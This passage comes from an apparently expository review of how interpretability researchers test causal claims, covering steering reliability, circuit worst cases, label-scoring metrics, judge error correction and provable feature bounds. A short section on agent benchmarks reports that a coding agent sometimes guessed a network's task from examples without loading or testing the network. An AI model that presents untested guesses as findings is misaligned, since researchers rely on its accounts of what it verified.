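Makelov and colleagues concede that the small network has no privileged description, since rotating its coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the real one. They also accept that the neurons in layer 8 could contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that the patch could be changing only one of them. They think this is unlikely, because the same argument would apply to almost any layer between two communicating parts, and even to random weights.

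The teams also disagree about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues treat a switch rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets more than 90% of the sentences right. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would reduce the preference by about 50% without changing any answer. But GPT-2 was much more confident than that, favouring the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average. A 46.7% fall in preference lowers those odds to about 6.5 to 1, a substantial change even though it rarely switches the answer. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with effects of this size could switch the answer reliably.

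Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. A direction that only makes the model give the source's answer would pass this test. The experiment with names is better evidence because it tested directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

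More recent work suggests that the problem isn't confined to neurons between attention heads. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds such effects in unmodified models on natural tasks, mostly through attention. It also shows that comparing a learned patch with a patch of the whole state can't reliably detect the illusion. In the small network, both patches have the same effect, so the comparison misses the illusion. In GPT-2's residual stream, patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than patching the whole state, so a larger effect doesn't prove there is an illusion. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds pathways to a real model that do nothing on ordinary test prompts, so researchers know which interventions succeed by the wrong mechanism and can score methods for detecting them. It is not yet known how often interventions succeed by the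 wrong mechanism in practice.

### Interventions that work only on average

Researchers usually report an intervention's average effect, which can hide many counterexamples. Suppose steering raises a model's preference for the intended answer by 2 points on 65 questions and lowers it by 1 point on 35 others. The average is a gain of 0.95 points, even though steering had the opposite of the intended effect on more than a third of the questions.

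*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports similar results from experiments with steering vectors, which are directions computed from the differences between activations on contrasting examples. For every prompt type used to make the vectors, the average effect was in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of samples moved the opposite way. On the six datasets where steering worked worst, about half of the samples moved the opposite way, and the average effect was sometimes also opposite to the one intended.

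*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found datasets in which steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the inputs. Much of the variation came from irrelevant factors, such as how a question presented the intended option. A vector meant to represent an opinion may therefore partly represent the format of the questions. Presenting the options in each possible way would reveal this, but adding questions in the original format might not.

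A quick comparison of the activation differences between individual pairs of examples can help predict unreliable steering. If the differences point in similar directions, steering with their average is more likely to work on new inputs. If they point in many directions, the average may represent few of them well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports that vectors for more steerable datasets stabilize after fewer examples.

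The same problem affects sparse autoencoder features. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a feature that seemed important for choosing between two names, based on its average effect over all sentences. Its activations showed that it was involved only when the names came in one order. The note recommends reporting the variation in the effect along with the average, and measuring how much of that variation a suspected factor explains. Testers should choose those factors beforehand to avoid the multiple-testing problem from the salmon study.

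A single input on which steering reduces a behaviour refutes the claim that steering always promotes it, but not the claim that it usually does. Someone planning to use a feature as a safety control needs to know the share of inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect, and what those inputs have in common.

### Looking for a circuit's worst cases

Researchers also make causal claims about circuits, which are sets of components that supposedly carry out a task together. To test a circuit, they run the model on one text but replace the contributions of everything outside the circuit with those from a run on another text. If the circuit carries out the task, the output should barely change.

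uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the pairs of texts on which this fails worst. They tested published circuits for three tasks: choosing the right name, completing the description of a Python function's parameters, and giving an end year later than the start year. For each task, they combined 1,000 texts with 1,000 replacement texts and compared the model's predictions $M$ with the circuit's predictions $C$ on all million pairs:

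$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,C) = \sum_t M(t)\,\log\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

Here $t$ ranges over possible next tokens. A value of zero means that the predictions are identical.

| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest value found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even on average, the circuit matched the model poorly. With natural logarithms, 5.15 means that the circuit typically gave the model's preferred tokens about 1/170 of the probability the model gave them. This test was harsher than the original tests, though, because the replacement text could also mention a different object and place, while the original datasets changed only the names.

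The worst cases suggest what the circuits leave out. For the name task, many involved a kiss or a necklace, so components outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. For the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one replacement text, and the circuit tended to copy the parameter name "file" from it. The year circuit's worst cases were less worrying. They paired a late start year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, with an early one such as 01, which leaves many, and the circuit's top answer still matched the model's in all ten.

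Such a search needs more texts when failures are rarer. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a cautious estimate of the 95th percentile at 95% confidence needs 1,282 independent samples, while their example for the 99.9th percentile at 99.9% confidence needs 31,236. They recommend counting their million pairs as only 1,000 samples because the pairs reuse the same 1,000 texts. The name dataset also contained only eight objects, so the largest value found may not be the worst possible.

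The algorithms in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) go beyond sampling by looking for circuits whose output provably stays within a set distance of the model's for every input in a continuous region, such as all small numerical changes to a given input. No counterexample can exist within that region. But the proof holds only for a fixed choice of replacement values, and a region of small changes may not include a sentence that mentions a new object.

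### Agents that propose and refute circuit hypotheses

Language models can also design and run causal tests. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HyVE, an agent that explains each component of a circuit it is given. HyVE inspects the component's activations, states a hypothesis, and writes code for an intervention that could refute it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to three in total.

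The main benchmark has 84 small networks built to carry out known programs, so the role of each of their 163 components is known. The agent had to assign each component one of five roles and work out the overall task. Human raters also scored how well the planned interventions tested the hypotheses for 17 of the components.

| Model running the agent | Component roles correct | Tasks correct | Code that ran without error | Quality of test plans (0–2) |
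|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

Always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44% of the components. The three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but often tested them badly. For example, the agent suggested that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words, but its planned test could only show whether the component mattered for spotting spam, not whether it combined information. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run.

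An agent can also reach the right answer without testing it. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same Claude model. The two identified the task equally often, but Claude Code ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In four others, it never loaded the network and guessed the task from examples.

Khan and colleagues then tried the agent on a circuit of ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude described eight correctly and two partly correctly, while GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had been best at identifying tasks in the small networks, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for its cause. One circuit is too few to rank the models, but these results are a good reason to check that an agent's explanation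 is based on an intervention that actually ran. When HyVE runs out of attempts, it keeps its last hypothesis as a tentative explanation, so users also need to know which explanations passed a test.

### When a failed intervention is not a counterexample

When an intervention doesn't have the predicted effect, the causal claim may be wrong, or the edit may be flawed. Edits made with a sparse autoencoder can be flawed because the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly. Suppose an activation is 10, the autoencoder reconstructs it as 8, and one feature contributes 1 of those 8. Replacing the activation with a reconstruction that leaves out the feature lowers it from 10 to 7, but removing the feature accounts for only 1 of those 3 units, and the other 2 are reconstruction error.

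Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the reconstruction error and changing only the feature's contribution:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $z$ and $z'$ are the feature values before and after the edit, and $D$ holds the features' directions. In the example, the activation becomes 9. A null edit, in which $z' = z$, should leave the model's output unchanged. If it doesn't, the tester's code is changing something besides the feature.

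Large edits can disrupt a model whatever they represent, which was one reason to doubt the steering results for "reasoning" features. A matched-size control tests for this by moving the activations just as far in random directions. If editing the feature changes 40% of answers and random edits change 35%, there is little evidence that the feature has a specific effect. Testers should also measure behaviour that the feature isn't supposed to influence, because an edit that damages grammar and arithmetic as much as the target task is probably doing general harm.

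The edited state may also be one that the model never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from the normal range from those that activate hidden pathways. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes an automatic check. It calculates how far a patched activation $a$ lies from the component's usual mean $\mu$, taking into account how its values normally vary together, as recorded in the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

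$$D_M = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

By default, the library flags distances above 2 and treats a flagged patch as suspicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between outputs. The distance threshold needs adjusting for the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions and roughly normal values, an ordinary activation has a distance of about 28, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost everything.

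A flag is also only a reason to look further. In the small network from Makelov and colleagues, patching the supposedly correct value $h_3$ produces $(-1, 0, 1)$, which is just as impossible in a normal run as the illusory $(0, 1, -1)$. Using values that the feature takes on real text reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because those values may never occur together with the base text's other activations.

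Backup pathways can also hide a feature's role. Suppose the output is the larger of two signals, and both equal 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, and only removing both lowers it to 0. Researchers can check for this by ablating likely backups together, or by removing both signals and then restoring one to see whether the behaviour returns. The addition circuit in Llama 3 8B contains such backup attention heads, so a component may contribute to addition even if the model can still add without it.

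## How far the tests themselves can be trusted

Researchers can check the scores they give to feature labels with mutation testing, a method software engineers use to check a set of tests. An engineer deliberately introduces an error into a program, such as changing a "less than" to a "less than or equal to", and runs the tests again. If every test still passes, the tests can't detect that kind of error. To check a scoring method, a researcher takes a label known to be right, introduces an error into it, and sees whether its score drops.

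### Planting errors in a correct label

For the neuron that is active on pictures of pets, "animal" and "dog" can be used as deliberately wrong labels. "Animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, and "dog" is too narrow but has perfect precision, so a tester who reports only recall or only precision will miss one of the errors. Intersection over union (IoU) detects both. It divides the number of pictures that fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one, which gives 1 for "pet", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.67 for "dog".

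Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. Both start from a list of the inputs that fit a correct label. The missing-labels test deletes each entry with a probability of one half, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test roughly doubles the list by adding random inputs, which makes the label too broad. A metric passes if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests. The team tried 18 metrics on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

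| Metric | Fell after labels were removed | Fell after labels were added | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |

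The percentages are shares of real units. Only the first five metrics passed. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC, also called AUROC, is the chance of ranking an active input above an inactive one.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a feature is active on 100 texts out of a million, and its label covers those 100 and 100 inactive ones. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 because half of the texts the label picks out are wrong. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions on active and inactive texts, falls only to 0.99995, because the label is right about nearly all of the 999,900 inactive texts. When a neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall could detect the extra labels. AUC is therefore reasonable for a test set with similar numbers of active texts and near misses, like the one Delisle and Tan used, but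 a poor choice for ordinary text.

Correlation passes the test when inputs are sampled uniformly, but fails when the sample combines top-activating and random inputs. The team's combined sample had 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activated the neuron most and 25 random ones. As with the label "year 2000 and 2001", the extra labels almost never fall on any of the random inputs, so the score usually can't change.

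Texts written by a language model cause the opposite problem. The tester counts them as fitting the label and everything in an ordinary collection as not fitting it, although some of that collection does fit. Because the list of fitting texts is incomplete, these evaluations tend to use metrics that ignore fitting texts missing from the list. Such metrics can't penalise a label for being too narrow. Boggust and colleagues note that detection and highlight scoring have the opposite weakness. Testers can use both generated and existing text, as Huang and colleagues did in their audit.

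Passing both tests is a minimum requirement for a metric. Cosine similarity passes, but it changes when a constant is added to all of a neuron's activations, even though that shift has nothing to do with the label. The tests corrupt the list of inputs that fit the label but not the label's wording, so they check the metric and not the language model that applies the label.

### Scores that don't depend on the label

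Replacing a feature's label with another feature's is a harsher form of damage, and it does test the scoring model. The score should fall to about chance. If it doesn't, something other than the label is producing the score.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found public test sets where a good score requires no label. In Neuronpedia's stored highlight-scoring runs for GPT-2 Small, inactive snippets had 3.6 highlighted tokens on average and active ones had 1.9. The difference comes from the code that builds the snippets. In active snippets, it highlights only tokens with at least 30% of the snippet's maximum activation, but it sets the number of highlights in inactive snippets by counting every active token, however weak. A rule that only counted highlights, and was given the number in inactive snippets, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for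 the language models that read the labels.

Stored snippets also reveal where the feature is active. The code cuts each 17-token snippet around the feature's peak activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token in 91% of active snippets. Always predicting a peak on the ninth token gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations.

This doesn't show that the language models used these cues. When Chen rebuilt the snippets so that the highlights no longer hinted at the answer, the score of one model, a local copy of Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001. Published rankings of features may therefore be sound. But a score of 0.84 means little by itself if counting highlights gives 0.97, so Chen recommends that every score be reported with the score of the best rule that ignores the label. A fair test is possible with passages cut at random positions. On these, a commercial model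 called Jev predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.331 from the right labels and 0.013 from shuffled ones.

A label's score should also stay the same after harmless changes, such as rewording that keeps its meaning. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied only the wording of labels and measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. The share was 82% in one model and 93% in another for detection, but 24% and 27% for highlight scoring. Most of the variation in highlight scores therefore had nothing to do with which feature the label described.

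### False alarms

A counterexample is only as good as the judgement that the text fits the label, or doesn't. Suppose a label is perfect, but the judge wrongly accepts 5% of candidate counterexamples, independently of one another. The chance of at least one spurious counterexample among 20 candidates is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A longer search makes this worse. With 100 candidates, the chance is over 99%.

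Requiring several counterexamples helps, but not if the search is long. The search for reasoning features required three of each kind from up to 50 texts. If 5% of the texts were bad, a perfect feature would still fail about 21% of the time, and if 20% were bad, it would fail more than 99% of the time. But bad texts can't easily explain how often the search succeeded in its first round. Even if 20% of the texts were bad, they would make the search succeed that early for only about 0.3% of features.

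If the aim is to estimate how often a label fails, a tester can correct for the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a correction based on a calibration set with human labels (2025). Let $q_1$ be the share of real failures that the judge recognizes, $q_0$ the share of non-failures it correctly rejects, and $\hat p$ the share of texts it calls failures. The standard estimate of the true failure rate is

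$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If a judge correctly labels 90% of failures ($q_1 = 0.9$) and 70% of non-failures ($q_0 = 0.7$), and it calls 36% of texts failures, the true failure rate is 10%. Corrections like this also matter when comparing two labelling methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations in which tests on raw judge scores often showed differences that didn't exist, while corrected tests kept the rate of such errors near the intended 5%.

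The correction is unreliable when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of the denominator. If the denominator falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the margin of error triples. The estimate also goes wrong if the calibration texts differ from the test texts. This is likely when a tester calibrates a judge on easy cases and then uses it on near misses, since judges disagree most about borderline texts. The correction also adjusts only a rate, so it can't identify which alleged counterexamples are real.

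### People as judges

People also make mistakes when judging whether a concept is present. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers mark which pictures showed a given concept. They chose neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", so the right answers were known, but individual workers were still wrong about 13% of the time.

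If 10 of 1,000 pictures show a lizard, a worker with that error rate will find about nine of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. Combining several answers with Bayes' rule helps. Let $\pi$ be the share of pictures that show the concept and $\eta$ the error rate. If all $m$ workers say yes, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{(1-\eta)^m\,\pi}{(1-\eta)^m\,\pi + \eta^m\,(1-\pi)}$$

If a concept appears in 1% of pictures ($\pi = 0.01$) and workers independently make errors 13% of the time ($\eta = 0.13$), the probability that a picture contains the concept is 6% when one worker says it does, 31% when two out of two do and 75% when three out of three do. Oikarinen and colleagues got better results in their crowdsourcing study by replacing the fixed 1% with an image model's estimate for each picture.

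The formula assumes that the workers' mistakes are independent, but an ambiguous text may mislead all of them in the same way. Labels about law or chemistry may need experts to judge whether they fit a text. It is probably worth showing a disputed counterexample to a few careful readers who know neither the activation nor what the tester hopes to find. Including some texts with known answers also lets the tester estimate those readers' error rate.

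### New texts and known answers

A tester who tries many texts and reports the most striking one is selecting partly for luck. To avoid this, the tester can state the suspected fault and test it on texts that weren't used to find it. Someone who finds that a "coffee" feature is active on "coffin" could write 20 new sentences containing "coffin" or "coffer", have someone else confirm that none mentions coffee, and count how many activate the feature. Chen did the equivalent with one of the highlight-counting rules, which used only a run's highlights. The rule scored 0.905 when Chen found it after looking at the data. Chen then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844.

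High scores can also disappear on new samples. In Pythia 160M, van der Ben and colleagues attribute 59% of the variation in simulation scores to the random choice of activating examples, and less than 7% to the type of SAE. When they drew new examples, the ten highest-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores hid this because they stayed fairly stable. Anyone who picks features for their high scores should therefore score them again on new examples before relying on them.

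New texts can't show whether the whole procedure works, because nobody knows the right answers for most features. Showing that requires a positive control, a case where the right answer is known, which the search for reasoning features lacked. Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose classes are known, such as the neurons in a classifier's last layer. They used each metric to score every neuron with every candidate label, then measured how well it ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, but got 0.66 when computed on top-and-random samples.

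Last-layer neurons are an easier case than most hidden features, because training gave them one definite meaning. A tester of language-model features could build controls closer to the real task. For example, a short program that outputs 1 on the names of weekdays and 0 elsewhere can stand in for a feature. The tester gives the search some correct labels, such as "days of the week", and some damaged ones, such as "days and months", without marking which are which. If the search refutes 16 of 20 damaged labels and 1 of 20 correct ones, the tester should report both numbers. Random-network controls can't replace this test, because they test whether training produced the feature.

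### Finding where the fault lies

Even a real disagreement between label and feature doesn't show which of them to fix. It helps to rule out the cheapest explanations first.

| What the tester finds | Probable source of the fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's published examples no longer give their published values | The test code | Fix it and discard the results |
| Careful readers disagree about whether the text fits the label | The text or the label's wording | Drop the text or define the borderline cases |
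| Imitations of the feature's examples activate it, but texts written from the label don't | The label | Rewrite it |
| Imitations of its examples don't activate it reliably either | The feature | Publish its sensitivity, or retrain the SAE |
| The model's own predictions also change between the two texts | Possibly the model | Check whether the feature reflects a real change |

The first row describes a common kind of mistake, leaving out the special token that language models usually expect at the start of every text. A tester who did this could wrongly refute almost any label in the directory. When Chen left the token out, activations recomputed on stored snippets had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's values, compared with 0.98 when it was included. Without the token, the first real word produced an abnormally large activation and accounted for most of the SAE's total activity.

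Paraphrase tests assume that the model treats two texts with the same meaning alike. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced single words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and GPT-2 predicted a different next word in 21% of cases. A feature that changes along with the prediction may accurately reflect what the model does. The 21% probably includes some trivial changes, because the top prediction can switch between "a" and "the" when both are almost equally likely. WordNet also lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so some replacements may have changed the meaning.

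If the model's prediction stays the same but the feature switches off, the problem is more likely to be in the SAE. If a simple classifier trained on the model's activations still detects the concept in the changed text, the information is there and the feature has missed it. Li and colleagues found this pattern. Changing one token switched many features, but such classifiers missed only slightly more texts.

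### What an empty search shows

Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent texts and the label predicts all of them correctly. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a label is tested on 300 texts without a failure, the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. This limit applies only to the kind of text sampled, so a label that passes on 300 news articles could still fail on half of all recipes.

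The relevant $n$ is also often smaller than the total number of texts. If only three of the 300 texts mention a weekday, only those three can reveal a missed firing of a "days of the week" feature, and the true rate of missed firings could be as high as 63% even if the feature fires on all three. To bound the rate of missed firings, the tester has to sample from texts that fit the label, and to bound the rate of unexpected firings, from texts that activate the feature. If the judge notices only 60% of failures, the upper bound rises from $3/n$ to $5/n$.

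A directed search that finds no failures doesn't put a limit on the failure rate. If a fuzzer tries 30,000 texts without finding a failure, that doesn't show that the rate is below 0.01%, because the texts are derived from a few starting sentences. They aren't independent, and they don't represent any kind of text that people write. Testing with counterexamples written by a language model doesn't limit the rate either, since the model may miss the same cases every time.

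A tester can estimate the failure rate on ordinary text from a search that favours difficult texts, but only by knowing how strongly the search favours them. Suppose near misses make up 1% of ordinary text and half of the test, and the label fails on 20% of near misses and 1% of everything else. The failure rate is 10.5% on the test, but on ordinary text it is $0.01 \times 0.20 + 0.99 \times 0.01$, or about 1.2%. Oikarinen and colleagues used this kind of reweighting, called importance sampling, in their crowdsourcing study. They showed workers mostly pictures that strongly activated the neuron and probably contained the concept, then weighted each picture to undo the selection. This took about one-thirtieth as many pictures as uniform sampling for the same accuracy. The correction usually isn't possible with a fuzzer, because nobody knows how likely the fuzzer was to produce any given text.

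Planted errors give an empty directed search some meaning. Say a tester thinks a label has a 50% chance of being too broad, and the search finds 80% of planted errors of that kind. If it finds nothing, the chance that the label is too broad falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 17\%$$

If the search finds only 20% of planted errors, the chance falls only to 44%. Both figures are probably optimistic, since errors someone thought to plant are likely easier to find than natural ones.

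### What a proof can add

Researchers can sometimes replace the search with a proof for small changes to a text. Ladner and Althoff did this for SAEs and for transcoders, which are similar networks trained to reproduce the output of one part of a layer.

The researchers first measured how much paraphrasing can change the 20 most active features at a chosen word. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one, so two lists of 20 that share 10 features score 0.33. The table gives the averages over layers for the SAEs.

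| Model | One synonym | Synonyms for all content words before the chosen word | Sentence rewritten by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These figures measure overlap at points found by a search, rather than at actual paraphrases. For each sentence, the team ran the paraphrases through the model, recorded the activations at the chosen word, and took the smallest box that contained them all. It then used gradients to search the box for the point with the lowest overlap, which may not correspond to any sentence. The paper's main example changes "someone" to "somebody" in a request to "culture a sample". The request's four biology features disappear at a point the search found in the box, but the paper doesn't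 show that they disappear in the sentence with "somebody".

The search also gives only an upper limit on the worst overlap, since a better search might find a lower one. A guarantee needs a lower limit that holds for every point. Let $h$ be the centre of the box and $\varepsilon_j$ the distance from the centre to the edge in coordinate $j$. Before any thresholding, a feature with encoder weights $w$ and constant $c$ always lies between

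$$w\cdot h + c - \sum_j |w_j|\,\varepsilon_j \quad\text{and}\quad w\cdot h + c + \sum_j |w_j|\,\varepsilon_j$$

A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. To illustrate with a top two, suppose feature A ranges from 6 to 8, B from 3 to 7, and C from 2 to 5. Only B can reach 6, so A is certain to stay. Both A and C can reach 3, so B might drop out.

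For layer 6 of GPT-2, this method could guarantee only two or three of the top 20 features. The others may well survive every real paraphrase, but the method can't prove it, because the box includes many combinations of values that no sentence produces, and a wider box allows more features to compete.

Stable features would mean little if the SAE misrepresented the model. An SAE that activated the same features on every text would have perfect overlap. Ladner and Althoff therefore also look for the smallest $\delta$ for which they can prove that

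$$|h_j - \mathrm{SAE}(h)_j| \le \delta$$

for every coordinate $j$ and every point $h$ in the box. They start with a guess, halve it after each successful proof and double it after each failure, then narrow the range. In GPT-2, the gap between model and SAE grew in later layers. This wasn't just because the proofs were loose, since the largest gap that a gradient search could find grew too. Retraining the layer 6 SAE to keep the gap small lowered the proven limit by about 90%, but barely changed how many features stayed active. The team attributes this to GPT-2 itself being sensitive to paraphrase.

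The bounds apply to one layer at a time. Each layer's box comes from the paraphrases the team ran, so a new paraphrase could fall outside it. A proof for the whole model would have to show that every output from one layer's box falls inside the next layer's box, and the layer 6 boxes are about five times too small for that.

The bounds also don't certify what a label means, and other provable explanations have the same limit. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) proves which parts of an input are enough to keep a classifier's prediction unchanged, but not what any internal feature represents. In the "culture a sample" example, three of the eight most active features survived the attack. Their Neuronpedia labels concern copyright and licensing, cultural practices, and data structures in programming. None fits a sentence about growing a laboratory sample.
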